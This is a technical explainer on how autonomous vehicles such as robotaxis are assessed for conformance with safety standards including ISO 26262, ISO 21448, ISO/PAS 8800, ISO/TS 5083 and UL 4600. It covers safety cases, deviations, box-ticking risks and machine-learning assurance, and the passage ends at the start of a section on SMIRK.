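# Conformance Assessment and Monitoring of Autonomous Systems under Safety Standards

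## What conformance means and which standards apply

Conformance assessment is checking whether a product, process or organisation meets the requirements of a standard. Inspectors have long done this for boilers, lifts and car brakes. Autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, driverless mine trucks and some drones are harder to assess because no person stands by to correct a mistake, and because developers train important parts of the system on data instead of writing rules for them. Engineers call these parts learned components. A typical example is the software that detects pedestrians in a camera image.

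Suppose a company is about to release a driverless taxi in an American city. The taxi has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within set conditions. Those conditions, called the system's operational design domain (ODD), might be surface streets inside the city limits, at up to 35 miles per hour, day or night, in any weather except snow or flooding. What must the company show, to whom, and for how long?

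Federal law requires fairly little before release. The company itself declares that the vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, a set of tests of specific safety features that mostly concern conventional vehicles. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) calls these rules necessary but not sufficient for safety. After release, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, can investigate and require a recall. In Europe, the same taxi would need a government authority's approval before release. Insurers, business partners and city officials may want more than the law requires, and voluntary safety standards give them specific requirements to ask for.

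The work continues for as long as the taxis are on the road, because the streets and the software change. The company therefore needs a safety management system (SMS), a set of processes for finding, controlling and tracking safety risks over the product's life.

### Meeting a standard and being safe

The basic vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". "Conformity" and "conformance" mean the same thing here. Because only stated requirements count, a system can conform and still pose a danger that no written requirement addresses.

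Emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department later put the number at 74. Many problems of this kind involved no crash. A car met a situation it could not handle and stopped where it was, which lowered its own risk of a collision but left a fire engine waiting behind it. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard on electronic faults, defines harm as physical injury or damage to persons, and a hazard as a source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. A taxi that stops as designed has not malfunctioned, so its maker could meet every requirement in ISO 26262 and the taxi could still hold up an ambulance. Koopman and Widen conclude that the definitions need to change. Koopman has a stake in that question because he helped draft UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products.

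According to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the requirements of UL 4600 are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety argument. When UL Standards & Engagement published the first edition in 2020, it stated that the standard set no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. The developer proposes that level and has to defend it, so two companies could both conform while accepting quite different risks.

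Koopman and Widen say that a company that cares only about compliance will interpret each definition in whichever way costs least. They offer no measurements to support this, but it is a good reason to read a developer's interpretation of a clause before reading the test results under it. ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity conveys assurance but does not by itself give a contractual or legal guarantee.

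### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC classify assessments by the assessor's interests. In a first-party assessment, the provider checks its own product. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the product, as when a taxi operator audits the manufacturer before buying a fleet. In a third-party assessment, the assessor must be independent of the provider and have no user interest in the product.

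If the taxi company hires an outside consultant to check conformance on its behalf and under its control, ISO/IEC still count the check as first-party. They list a regulator that enforces consumer-protection law as an example of a second party, because it represents users.

UL 4600 uses different terms. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes conformance as resting on both self-assessment and independent assessment. The developer's own technical staff carry out the self-assessment, which the first edition called "self-audit"; UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) records the change of name. Someone outside the development team carries out the independent assessment, but that person may still work for the company. An assessment can therefore be independent in UL 4600's sense and first-party in ISO/IEC's, so a reader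 who sees "independent" in a press release should check which sense the company means.

After a successful assessment, a first party issues a declaration and a third party issues a certification. Accreditation is a third party's statement that an assessing body is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. If a certificate has to stay valid over time, the issuer repeats some of the checks (ISO/IEC call this surveillance) and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product no longer meets the requirements.

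Governments have their own procedures alongside this scheme. Under type approval, which the UN and EU rules use, an authority approves a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the rules and the government checks later. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, self-certification is a declaration rather than certification.

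### Why learned components upset older practice

In conventional safety engineering, engineers write down what the software must do, break that into smaller requirements, write code for each and test the code against them. An assessor can then trace any requirement to its code and test, or any line of code back to the requirement it serves. This practice fits an assumption that Koopman and Widen find underlying ISO 26262, which is that a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent.

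A pedestrian detector has no such chain. Nobody can specify, pixel by pixel, what a pedestrian looks like, so the developer collects labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts a very large number of internal values, called weights, until the detector's outputs agree with the labels often enough. An assessor who inspects the trained detector finds weights that don't correspond to any particular requirement.

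The detector's behaviour then depends on its training images. Koopman and Widen warn that if few people in the training data wear yellow, the system may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. It might also classify the yellow tape around an emergency scene as a harmless piece of plastic. Both failures would come from images that looked adequate to the people who assembled them, even though the code contains no errors.

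Retraining also makes it harder to tell which tests to repeat. When a programmer corrects one function, a reviewer can see which lines changed and which tests they affect. Retraining the detector to fix its errors with yellow clothing may change every weight, and may unintentionally make it worse at detecting cyclists at dusk. Test results from the old version therefore can't be relied on for the new one unless someone shows that they still apply.

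Developers also can't specify every hazard a car will meet on the road. One robotaxi following a jointed bus tracked the front half, ignored the back half and drove into it. Developers can then add jointed buses to the requirements, but Koopman and Widen worry about a "heavy tail" of hazards, a large number of different dangers each of which is very rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 kinds of hazard exist and each turns up once in 100 million miles. A car then meets one of them every 10,000 miles. A test programme of a million miles will run into about 100 kinds, and if the developer fixes every one, 9,900 remain and the rate has fallen by only one per cent. More test driving would do little to reduce that rate, so a developer who expects a heavy tail needs a design that copes with unfamiliar situations and a way to keep learning after release.

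Removing the driver creates a separate problem for ISO 26262, whether or not the vehicle uses machine learning. The standard sets the strictness of its requirements by rating each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability. Controllability is the driver's chance of avoiding harm by reacting in time, and a driverless taxi has no driver to rate. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead rating how reliably the vehicle can hand over to its own fallback, such as a controlled stop on the shoulder, before a fault becomes dangerous, and how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do. It offers these ratings as a supplement for standards bodies to consider.

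### The safety case

If a developer cannot trace a detector to a complete specification, it can still argue openly that the system is safe enough and let others challenge the argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. UL 4600 took its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard. The argument supports claims, which are statements that can be true or false. One small branch of the taxi's safety case might run as follows.

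- Claim: after a collision, the taxi does not make anyone's injuries worse by moving.
- Argument: the taxi moves only once it has accounted for every person who was near it at the moment of impact. Its sensors can find someone lying beside or underneath it, and if a sensor is blocked the taxi stays where it is and calls a remote operator.
- Evidence: track tests with dummies under and around the car, tests with sensors deliberately blocked, and records of how quickly remote operators respond.

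Koopman and Widen describe a real accident in which another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but struck the pedestrian too. It stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled towards the side of the road with the person underneath. A developer could easily have claimed that "after a collision, the taxi moves safely out of traffic" and supported this with hundreds of clean test runs. Even if every run were genuine, the claim would still be false, because the argument doesn't address where the injured person is. An assessor who reads only the test results will miss this omission.

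The phrase "in a given environment" also needs care. A human driver or pilot normally decides when conditions have become too bad to continue. The taxi must itself detect that a downpour on a day forecast to be sunny has taken it outside its ODD, and then respond reasonably. Koopman and Widen would therefore remove the phrase from the definition. A developer who keeps it can meet much of their objection by including claims about how the taxi detects the edge of its ODD and what it does there.

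### The main road-vehicle standards

Five documents matter most for the taxi. The four from ISO all have titles beginning *Road vehicles*, so engineers refer to them by number.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor, a software defect, or a failed power supply. It does not address how well the system performs when everything works. Its part on software, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), belongs to the second edition, and ISO confirmed it in 2024. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022) attributes these hazards to insufficient specification and to performance limits in the sensors and algorithms. Engineers call this subject SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality".

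ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles*, 2024) covers the risk from errors and inadequate outputs of a vehicle's AI elements, chiefly those that use machine learning. ISO/TS 5083 (*Road vehicles*, 2025) covers the ADS as a whole, from design to operation, for Levels 3 and 4 of driving automation. Level 3 requires a person to be ready to take over on request, while Level 4 does not as long as the vehicle stays within its ODD. UL 4600 has the widest scope of the five because its safety case includes the infrastructure, services and support processes on which the vehicle's safety depends.

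| Standard and current edition | What it covers | What the developer does | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, second edition, 2018 | Hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems | Rates hazardous events, sets safety requirements to match, controls design, verification and changes | Yes |
| ISO 21448, first edition, 2022 | Hazards without a fault | Looks for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduces the unknown ones, keeps checking during operation | Yes; largely guidance |
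| ISO/PAS 8800, first edition, December 2024 | Errors and inadequate outputs of AI elements in the vehicle | Sets safety requirements for the AI element, checks data quality, gathers evidence for an assurance argument | Yes |
| ISO/TS 5083, first edition, April 2025 | The ADS at Levels 3 and 4 | Sets criteria for acceptable risk, verifies and validates the ADS, monitors it in the field, manages changes | Yes |
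| UL 4600, third edition, March 2023 | The safety case for the whole autonomous product | Builds and maintains the safety case, responds to lists of "prompt elements" (topics it must or should address), has the case assessed | Yes |

"Voluntary" means that the publisher cannot compel anyone. A law, a regulator or a purchase contract can still make any of the five binding.

Most of these editions will soon be replaced. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 8 of the next ISO 26262, which covers supporting processes such as change management. A second edition of ISO 21448 has been at the working-draft stage since July 2026. ISO added a revision of ISO/TS 5083 to its work programme in December 2025, only seven months after publication. ISO has also begun replacing ISO/PAS 8800, which is a Publicly Available Specification, a type of document ISO uses when a need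 is urgent and a full standard is not ready. On 7 October 2026, it registered a project for general requirements on AI safety, ISO 8800-2, with a companion on definitions, ISO 8800-1. UL 4600 is the exception, as its third edition was still the latest in June 2026.

### Choosing and combining them

The developer starts with the law of each place where the taxi will operate, since no voluntary standard can replace a legal requirement. Which standards apply then depends largely on the human's role. A driver-assistance feature that a person supervises at all times falls under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but ISO/TS 5083 does not cover it, and UL 4600 does not cover the driver's vigilance. For a Level 3 system, *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that UL 4600 covers the functions that do not involve the driver. A driverless Level 4 taxi falls under all five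 standards if it has learned components, as every current one does.

ISO/TS 5083 exempts any ADS that was already in operation or under development when the document was published in April 2025. A company that began work in 2022 can therefore set it aside without any nonconformity. The company would still do better to use it, at least to compare its field monitoring plan with what ISO now expects.

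How the standards divide the work becomes clearer with a single failure. The taxi does not see a pedestrian:

- If a camera cable has come loose, the problem belongs to ISO 26262.
- If the camera works but low sun blinds it, ISO 21448 applies.
- If the image is clear and the detector misses the person because the training data had too few people in yellow, the developer turns to ISO/PAS 8800, and to ISO 21448 for the effect on the vehicle.
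- How often such a miss may injure someone is a question of risk acceptance criteria, which the developer sets under ISO/TS 5083.
- If the depot was supposed to clean the lens and nobody did, the safety case under UL 4600 has to cover the depot.

Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, recommend combining UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 because they consider ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for Levels 3 to 5. The two documents fit together well because ISO/TS 5083 sets out activities in the order of a development project, and their results become evidence for the claims that UL 4600 expects. Shinde and colleagues likewise use UL 4600 for the overarching safety case and the other standards for narrower subjects. UL 4600 allows a developer to use work done under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 but does not require it. A company that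 already has engineers trained in both would waste effort by redoing that work in another form.

Combining ISO 26262 with UL 4600 exposes one disagreement, over how to add up risk. In practice, car makers who follow ISO 26262 judge hazards one at a time and call the vehicle safe when no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. UL 4600 covers the risk of the whole item and highly recommends summing the risks of individual hazards. If a vehicle has 200 hazards that each cause one injury per 100 million miles, each may look acceptable alone, but together they cause one injury every 500,000 miles. A developer who copies a finished ISO 26262 analysis into a UL 4600 safety case still needs to add up the risks, and the total may force a change in the design or a smaller ODD.

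Before an assessment begins, the company should record which edition of each standard it is using, and for which vehicle, software version and ODD. Three of the five documents are under revision and a replacement for a fourth is in preparation, so an assessment could easily begin under one edition and finish under the next.

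## Answering UL 4600 clause by clause

Most product standards set tests with limits, such as a car's maximum stopping distance, but UL 4600 sets no such limits for driving. "We're standardizing the safety case," its lead technical contributor, Philip Koopman, said in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The taxi's developer may choose any sensors, software and tests, but it must follow the standard's requirements when explaining why the taxi is acceptably safe. An assessor then judges the explanation.

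Work on UL 4600 began in 2018, a month after a self-driving Uber prototype struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. That April Michael Wagner, chief executive of the safety firm Edge Case Research, gave a talk on autonomous vehicles at a UL event, and Deborah Prince, a standards manager at UL, began discussing a standard with him. A panel of 31 experts approved the text after hundreds of outside comments, and UL published it in April 2020. Uber, Aurora and Argo AI had people on the panel, so some of the companies that would have to answer the standard helped to write it. The panel also included people from an insurer, the Center for Auto Safety and the US Department of Transportation.

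The third edition is 291 pages long. Its chapters start with the safety case and hazards, then cover autonomy functions, engineering process and testing, and end with maintenance, metrics and assessment. Each clause states a requirement, followed by a list of prompt elements, which are the topics the safety case must or should address.

The standard gives the developer a good deal of freedom in how to work. According to UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), which describes the first edition, a developer must produce certain documents, such as a log of hazards, but can use any reasonable way of finding the hazards. The developer also doesn't have to work in the order of the clauses, and can keep its existing development process and arrange its safety case as it sees fit. The assessor still has to find the answer to every clause, so the developer should keep an index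 from each clause to the claims and evidence that answer it. Building that index at the end, from documents that engineers wrote for other purposes, is much harder than keeping it from the start.

### Prompt elements and deviations

The prompt elements range from the obvious to the strange. One concerns lightning striking a moving vehicle, and another concerns a black tyre tread on fresh black asphalt. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, compare them to the question "Have you considered this?" The developer has to consider each situation on the list and argue that the risk is acceptable, even if the taxi can't drive through it normally.

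How much freedom the developer has to leave an element out depends on the element's grade.

| Grade | What the developer does | When it may deviate |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Addresses the element in the safety case | Never |
| Required | Addresses the element in the safety case | Only if the element cannot apply to the product, as with a prompt about machine learning when the product uses none |
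| Highly recommended | Addresses the element or explains why not | For a recorded reason that stands up to the assessor's scrutiny |
| Recommended | Treats the element as optional good practice | Freely |

The "highly recommended" grade causes the most argument, because a developer can nearly always think of a reason to deviate. For example, adding up the risks of all hazards is a highly recommended element (6.1.1.3.a, according to Koopman and Widen). Suppose the taxi company skips the sum and records that its engineers have always judged hazards one at a time under ISO 26262. This explains the omission, but it gives the assessor no grounds for believing that the total risk is acceptable. The assessor should reject the deviation unless the company can bound the total risk in some other way.

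Developers can also confuse a deviation with a limit on the ODD. The taxi's ODD excludes snow, but its developer cannot mark every prompt about snow as inapplicable for that reason. Under the scope text of the third edition (UL, 2023), a developer who excludes a condition from the ODD must argue that the exclusion does not itself create unacceptable risk. In UL's example, unforecast snow begins to fall during a trip. The developer argues that the vehicle can end the trip by stopping in its lane, and then needs evidence that such snow is rare enough in the operating area to make the danger from an occasional stopped car acceptable. The argument might therefore work in Phoenix but fail in Denver for the same vehicle and software.

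UL's other example concerns unpaved roads without lane markings. A developer can keep the vehicle off them with a map and a geographical boundary. But road crews sometimes strip the surface from an ordinary street and leave it open to traffic with no markings for a few days, so the developer also has to show that it will learn of such streets quickly.

UL 4600 leaves out some subjects, mainly human control, and the taxi company has to cover them by other means. If the taxi hands control to a remote driver, the standard covers whether the vehicle transmits the right data and responds properly to commands, but not whether a person can drive it safely from a desk. If a vehicle is designed to give its driver ten seconds' warning before handing over, the standard covers whether it does so, but not whether ten seconds is long enough. A company whose safety case relies on remote staff could therefore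 satisfy every clause and still have no good evidence that those staff do their job well.

### One clause from text to verdict

Clause 8.4.1 deals with perception, the part of the system that works out what is around the vehicle. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes the clause based on the draft the panel voted on in December 2019. The developer must support the claim that perception performs acceptably. The evidence must include the false negative rate, which covers real objects the system misses, and the false positive rate, which covers "ghost" objects it reports when nothing is there. The developer can also add "other relevant metrics".

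Most of the wording in that public draft (UL, 2019) went into the first edition unchanged. The second edition revised the requirements on sensors and object tracking in the same chapter, according to UL's list of changes. The draft is good enough to show how a clause works, but a company working to the third edition should take the exact text from the current document, which anyone can read free on UL's website after registering.

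In this invented example, the taxi company starts by writing a claim that, within the ODD, the taxi detects pedestrians reliably enough to avoid hitting them at speeds up to 35 miles per hour. Clause 8.4.1 gives no figure for "reliably enough", so the company must derive one from the risk it has decided to accept for the whole taxi. Its analysis allows the detector to miss one in every 1,000 pedestrians it encounters, because other safeguards will prevent most of the collisions these misses could cause.

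The evidence comes from 40,000 recorded encounters with pedestrians, labelled by hand. The detector misses 24 of them, or 0.6 in every 1,000. Ghost objects make the taxi brake hard about once every 5,000 miles, and a separate part of the safety case contains the argument that this rarely leads to a rear-end collision. The company now has both compulsory measurements, and both are within its limits.

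The company has not measured how far away pedestrians are when the detector first finds them. Metrics beyond the two error rates are optional, so it may leave this one out. It still writes a short deviation record with the clause, the software version, the engineer who approved the decision and the reason for it. The reason given is that the two rates already describe the detector's performance.

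An assessor who reads this record should consider the taxi's stopping distance. At 35 miles per hour, a taxi that takes half a second to react and then brakes firmly on a dry road needs about 25 metres to stop. If the detector first finds a pedestrian at 15 metres, the company counts a success even though the taxi cannot stop in time. The 40,000 encounters may include hundreds of such late detections, and the assessor could not tell from the record. The omitted metric is optional, but without it the evidence does not support the claim, so the assessor records a finding against clause 8.4.1.

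The company can answer the finding by measuring the distance at first detection and showing that it is nearly always more than 25 metres. If many detections come at 15 metres, the company could improve the detector or lower the taxi's top speed to 25 miles per hour, at which the taxi stops in just under 15 metres. Either change will affect other parts of the safety case, which the company will also have to revise.

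Wagner and Carlan call an argument valid if its premises, if true, would give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. The taxi company's figures were accurate, but its argument was invalid because they would not have justified the conclusion even if it had tested a million encounters. If the company had measured distance but used badly labelled recordings, its argument would have been valid but unsound. Assessors need different skills to catch these mistakes, because they can find the gap in reasoning by reading carefully but have to go back to the recordings to find the bad labels.

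### The self-assessment and the independent assessment

In the self-assessment, the developer's specialists examine the technical merits of the safety case. They know the system best but are also the most likely to share the assumptions of the colleagues who built it.

The independent assessor's job has changed since the first edition. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide that Koopman last updated in September 2021, describes the earlier job as mainly an audit of completeness and traceability, in which the assessor checked that every requirement had an answer and every claim led to some evidence. The taxi company's answer to clause 8.4.1 could have passed such an audit because it included both error rates, its links worked, and the grade permitted the deviation. Only the self-assessment had a good chance of catching the missing distances.

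The second edition, published in March 2022, expanded the independent assessor's role. Koopman (2022) explains on the web page for *The UL 4600 Guidebook* that the assessor now examines both the form and the technical substance of the safety case. An assessor from inside the company must work independently of the developers. Descriptions of the older arrangement are still easy to find, and a company that relies on one may hire an auditor who can check documents but cannot judge a pedestrian detector, which would not satisfy the current edition.

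At the end, the assessor writes a report on how far the developer has met the requirements of the standard. The report does not reproduce the safety case. The developer need not show the safety case to the public or to any other company, or announce that an assessment took place. "The only people that know about it are the people in the room," Koopman told Mobility Engineering Tech in 2020. Conformance did not bring a special certificate.

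This secrecy is understandable, since competitors could learn a great deal about how the taxi works from a full safety case. But a city official who hears that the taxi "conforms to UL 4600" learns very little, because the developer chose the acceptable level of risk and the report need not state it. An official with any bargaining power should ask for that level, the list of deviations and the reasons for them, and the edition of the standard, software version and ODD that the assessor examined. The developer could supply most of this without disclosing its designs.

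Companies that publish something may disclose even less than an assessor's report does. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that PlusAI, which is developing driverless lorries for launch in 2027, put its "Safety Case Readiness" at 93.4 per cent in the first half of 2026. The number may help the company track progress, but an outsider cannot tell from it whether the remaining 6.6 per cent is paperwork about spare parts or the argument that the lorry will detect pedestrians.

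### An outside trial on Uber's framework

Developers keep their safety cases private, so outsiders have had few chances to try UL 4600 on a real one. The closest substitute is the safety case framework that Uber ATG, Uber's self-driving division, released for anyone to use in July 2019. Such a framework sets out the claims and how they fit together but leaves out the evidence. In 2021, Taguchi and Ishikawa compared Uber ATG's framework with the first edition of UL 4600 and published the results in the workshop proceedings of SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference.

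They calculated conformance ratios, which measure how much of the standard the framework satisfied. They also analysed the framework by following the structure of Uber ATG's own argument, to learn what kind of argument suits a self-driving vehicle.

The ratios don't measure Uber ATG's safety. Because no evidence was public, a match between the framework and a requirement could only mean that a suitable claim existed, and the claim might have been false. A missing answer is equally weak evidence, since the company may have had thorough procedures that it never published. Matching claims to requirements is also subjective. One reader may accept a general claim that the company keeps its vehicles in safe condition as an answer to a clause about inspection intervals, and another may not. If a chapter had only six requirements, two changed verdicts would move its ratio by a third.

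Uber ATG did not write its framework to UL 4600 or claim that it conformed. The company first published the framework more than eight months before the standard came out. According to Wagner and Carlan, however, a team at Edge Case Research reviewed the framework before publication, and UL's *Intent and key principles* names that firm as UL's partner in developing UL 4600. Aurora took over the framework when it bought Uber ATG in 2021.

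A developer can run the same comparison on its own safety case in a few days, with much better results because it has the evidence. The useful output is the list of requirements that nobody can find an answer to. Because the verdicts are subjective, the developer could have two people work through the clauses separately and then discuss every verdict they disagree on. Where they disagree, the claim is probably too vague for an independent assessor as well.

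### Does a list of prompts encourage box-ticking?

UL 4600 contains nearly 300 pages of prompts, and a team could treat them as a form to fill in. It could write a paragraph under each element and collect the signatures without ever asking what the standard leaves out. The result would still look thorough. An assessor faced with thousands of neat answers may find it hard to say that something is missing, particularly if it is also missing from the standard.

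Defenders of the standard reply that such a team would not conform. UL says the lists are incomplete and expects design teams to add whatever else matters for their product and its ODD. It describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient even for a well-formed safety case. A developer who has answered every prompt must therefore still argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Koopman also denies that the document's length creates pointless work. "You only have to do the stuff that matters," he told Mobility Engineering Tech, adding that the lists are there so that developers don't miss any of it.

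The reply is right about what the standard requires, but it doesn't show how teams behave. Someone has to decide which things matter, so a manager with a launch date can also use Koopman's advice as a reason to cut work. The grades limit that freedom for the mandatory and required elements. For the highly recommended ones, the protection depends on the assessor who reads the deviation records. Outsiders don't see the safety cases, so they can't check how many teams add their own prompts.

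Templates make the problem worse. Wagner and Carlan's framework gives developers a ready-made argument that begins with the claim that the "autonomous driver" is safe enough to operate in its ODD. Three branches support this claim. They cover whether the organisation is trustworthy, whether its engineers designed and tested the system rigorously, and whether it operates the system safely. The framework also attaches measurements to claims so that the company can notice when a claim stops being true. Edge Case Research has published the first nine levels of the argument and keeps the detailed templates for its own use. A small company could save months by starting from the framework, and would be less likely to forget a whole subject.

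It could also end up with several hundred claims that nobody in the company has thought about. Wagner and Carlan recognise part of this difficulty when they write that a general template has to offer some content without prescribing too much detail. They also invite readers to send in "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false or an argument might fail. A developer should do the same with its own safety case and reward the engineers who find them, because an engineer can't find flaws in a claim just by filling in a form.

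An assessor can test for box-ticking by asking which hazards in the log did not come from UL's lists. The log should show the source of each one. A taxi company that has studied San Francisco will have found dangers specific to the city, such as cable cars that stop in the middle of an intersection to let passengers off. If every entry matches a prompt in the standard, the team probably stopped looking too early. The assessor should then pick a few streets in the ODD, watch the traffic for an afternoon, and check whether the safety case covers what happens there.

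## Producing evidence for learned components

UL 4600 required the taxi company to report error rates for its pedestrian detector, but left the company to work out how low those rates must be and which recordings could demonstrate them. ISO/PAS 8800 gives car makers a process for this. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) developed a more detailed process at the University of York and describe it in the publicly available *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*.

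According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the ISO/PAS 8800 process begins with an assurance argument and safety requirements for the AI system, and continues with data management and model development. The developer derives the requirements from sources including the safety requirements already placed on the AI system, a definition of its possible inputs, and any shortcomings found in operation. AMLAS covers mostly the same activities in six stages and specifies the documents each stage should produce.

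Both processes rely on a risk figure set outside the process. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the developer has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the component, which Level 3 developers have not been able to do. AMLAS also takes the acceptable risk as an input. If the taxi company can't explain where its limit of one missed pedestrian in 1,000 came from, following either process won't provide the explanation.

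The company also has to decide which parts of the product each standard covers. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) starts with this step in a case study of a learned component that estimates a battery's charge. In the taxi, the trained detector falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while the ordinary code that delivers camera images to it stays under ISO 26262.

### From the hazard to the data

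The hazard is that the taxi hits a pedestrian it did not detect in time. The developer first writes a safety requirement for the detector without mentioning machine learning or any metric. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, its detection component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct positions. If the taxi also has a radar that makes it stop for any solid obstacle, the developer can require less of the detector.

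The developer then has to turn "identify" and "correct position" into quantities measurable on an image. AMLAS always calls for both performance and robustness requirements. For example, the detector might have to find at least 93 per cent of the people in a defined area (performance) and do so whatever their pose (robustness). The developer should also weigh errors by their consequences, since misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than misreading it as 30.

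AMLAS suggests a good way to check these requirements before training anything. The developer builds a simulated detector that meets them exactly and tests it in a simulated vehicle. This would have exposed the missing distances in the taxi company's answer to clause 8.4.1, since the detector could meet the requirement while the simulated taxi still hit people.

Requirements for the data come next, under four headings:

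- Relevance: the images come from cameras mounted where the taxi's cameras are.
- Completeness: they cover every kind of light, weather, clothing and posture in the ODD.
- Accuracy: the labels are right, and all labellers mark a half-hidden person in the same way.
- Balance: no important group is so rare that good results on everyone else conceal poor results on that group.

Completeness is the hardest to achieve because each added condition multiplies the number of combinations to cover. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a detector for 43 kinds of road sign, where seven times of day, seven types of weather and eight degrees of obstruction already produce 16,856 combinations. Most developers will have gaps, so they need to list the missing combinations and argue that each gap is tolerable.

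### Training, testing and the written record

The developer divides the data into three sets. Engineers train the model on the development data and compare candidate models on the internal test data. A separate team keeps the verification data and uses it only when the engineers consider the model ready for release.

The separate team should look for images that are likely to make the detector fail. The developers must not see these images, because they could then train the model to handle them without fixing the wider weakness. If a company tests on the verification data, retrains the model and tests on the same data again, that data has become development data and the company needs a new verification set.

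Mathematical proof can supplement these tests, but its scope is narrow. A proof may establish that the detector's output for one image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount, which is very little evidence of how the detector will perform on the same street in rain.

Engineers then test the detector in the vehicle against a defined set of scenarios. They may also run it in "shadow" mode, in which it processes live traffic while another system controls the car. They record the errors they expect to remain and design a response to each. For example, if the detector loses a pedestrian for a few frames, the taxi can assume the person is still there.

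| Step | Main AMLAS documents | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| System hazard | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system and its environment | Whether the acceptable risk has a figure and a source |
| Requirement on the component | Safety requirements allocated to the component | Whether the developer has justified any reliance on radar or people |
| Measurable requirement | Machine-learning safety requirements; validation results | Whether a detector that only just met them would keep the taxi safe |
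| Data requirement | Data requirements and justification; data generation log; data validation results | Which combinations of conditions are missing |
| Training | Model development log; internal test results | Why the team chose this model and detection threshold |
| Held-out testing | Verification log; verification results | Who could see the verification data, and when |
| Testing in the vehicle | Operational scenarios; integration testing results | Whether the scenarios represent the ODD |
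| Remaining weaknesses | Erroneous behaviour log | Whether the taxi has a tested response to each entry |

Each stage also produces a written argument that links its documents to the safety case. The full set is 34 items for one component, and a taxi may have dozens of components. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) warns that engineers must fill in and check argument templates by hand, which may not scale to large systems with several learned components.

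### ISO 26262 requirements that do not transfer

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, checked whether each requirement in the software part of ISO 26262 made sense for a trained model. They used the 2011 edition, so the clause numbers are out of date. They traced most of the difficulties to the model's lack of a specification and to weights that people can't interpret.

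They also estimated how many of the standard's verification and testing methods still apply, giving more weight to those it recommends most strongly. If engineers have no specification but can read the implementation, about half of the methods still apply. If they have a specification but can't read the implementation, 97 per cent of the testing methods still apply but only 26 per cent of the verification methods do. For a pedestrian detector, engineers have neither a specification nor an implementation they can read.

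| ISO 26262 practice | Why it fails for a trained detector | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete specification of each software unit | Nobody can define every pedestrian | The strongest partial specification available, plus requirements for the data |
| Tracing code to requirements | No weight belongs to a particular requirement | Tracing each safety requirement to data requirements and test results |
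| Code coverage | A single image can exercise nearly all the code | Coverage of the conditions in the ODD; measures of which artificial neurons the tests activate |
| Inspection and walk-through | Reviewers can't follow the reasoning in the weights | Review of data, labels and training log; analysis of why individual tests passed or failed |
| Rules for writing code | A trained model has no variable names or pointers | Documented training practice and checked training tools |
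| Correcting every known error | Some test errors nearly always remain | A maximum error rate, and a vehicle design that tolerates the errors |

A partial specification states something that must be true of every pedestrian or of every correct output. Salay and Czarnecki give the example that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall. Another is that moving a person slightly to the right in the picture should not change the answer. Engineers can use such rules to generate test images or to check the detector's output while the taxi is driving.

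Sometimes ordinary code is the best replacement. Detecting all pedestrians within 10 metres needs machine learning, but engineers can specify and program a function that detects obstacles within 10 metres using suitable sensors. Salay and Czarnecki would require the developer to program a function wherever that is acceptable. The taxi would still need its learned detector to predict what a person on the pavement will do, but it would not depend on that detector alone to avoid hitting someone.

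The rest of ISO 26262 is still useful without these requirements. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, recommend putting the new evidence into the documents the standard already requires, starting with the concept for the whole vehicle function. Assessors who know the standard would then know where to find it.

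### SMIRK, an openly published case

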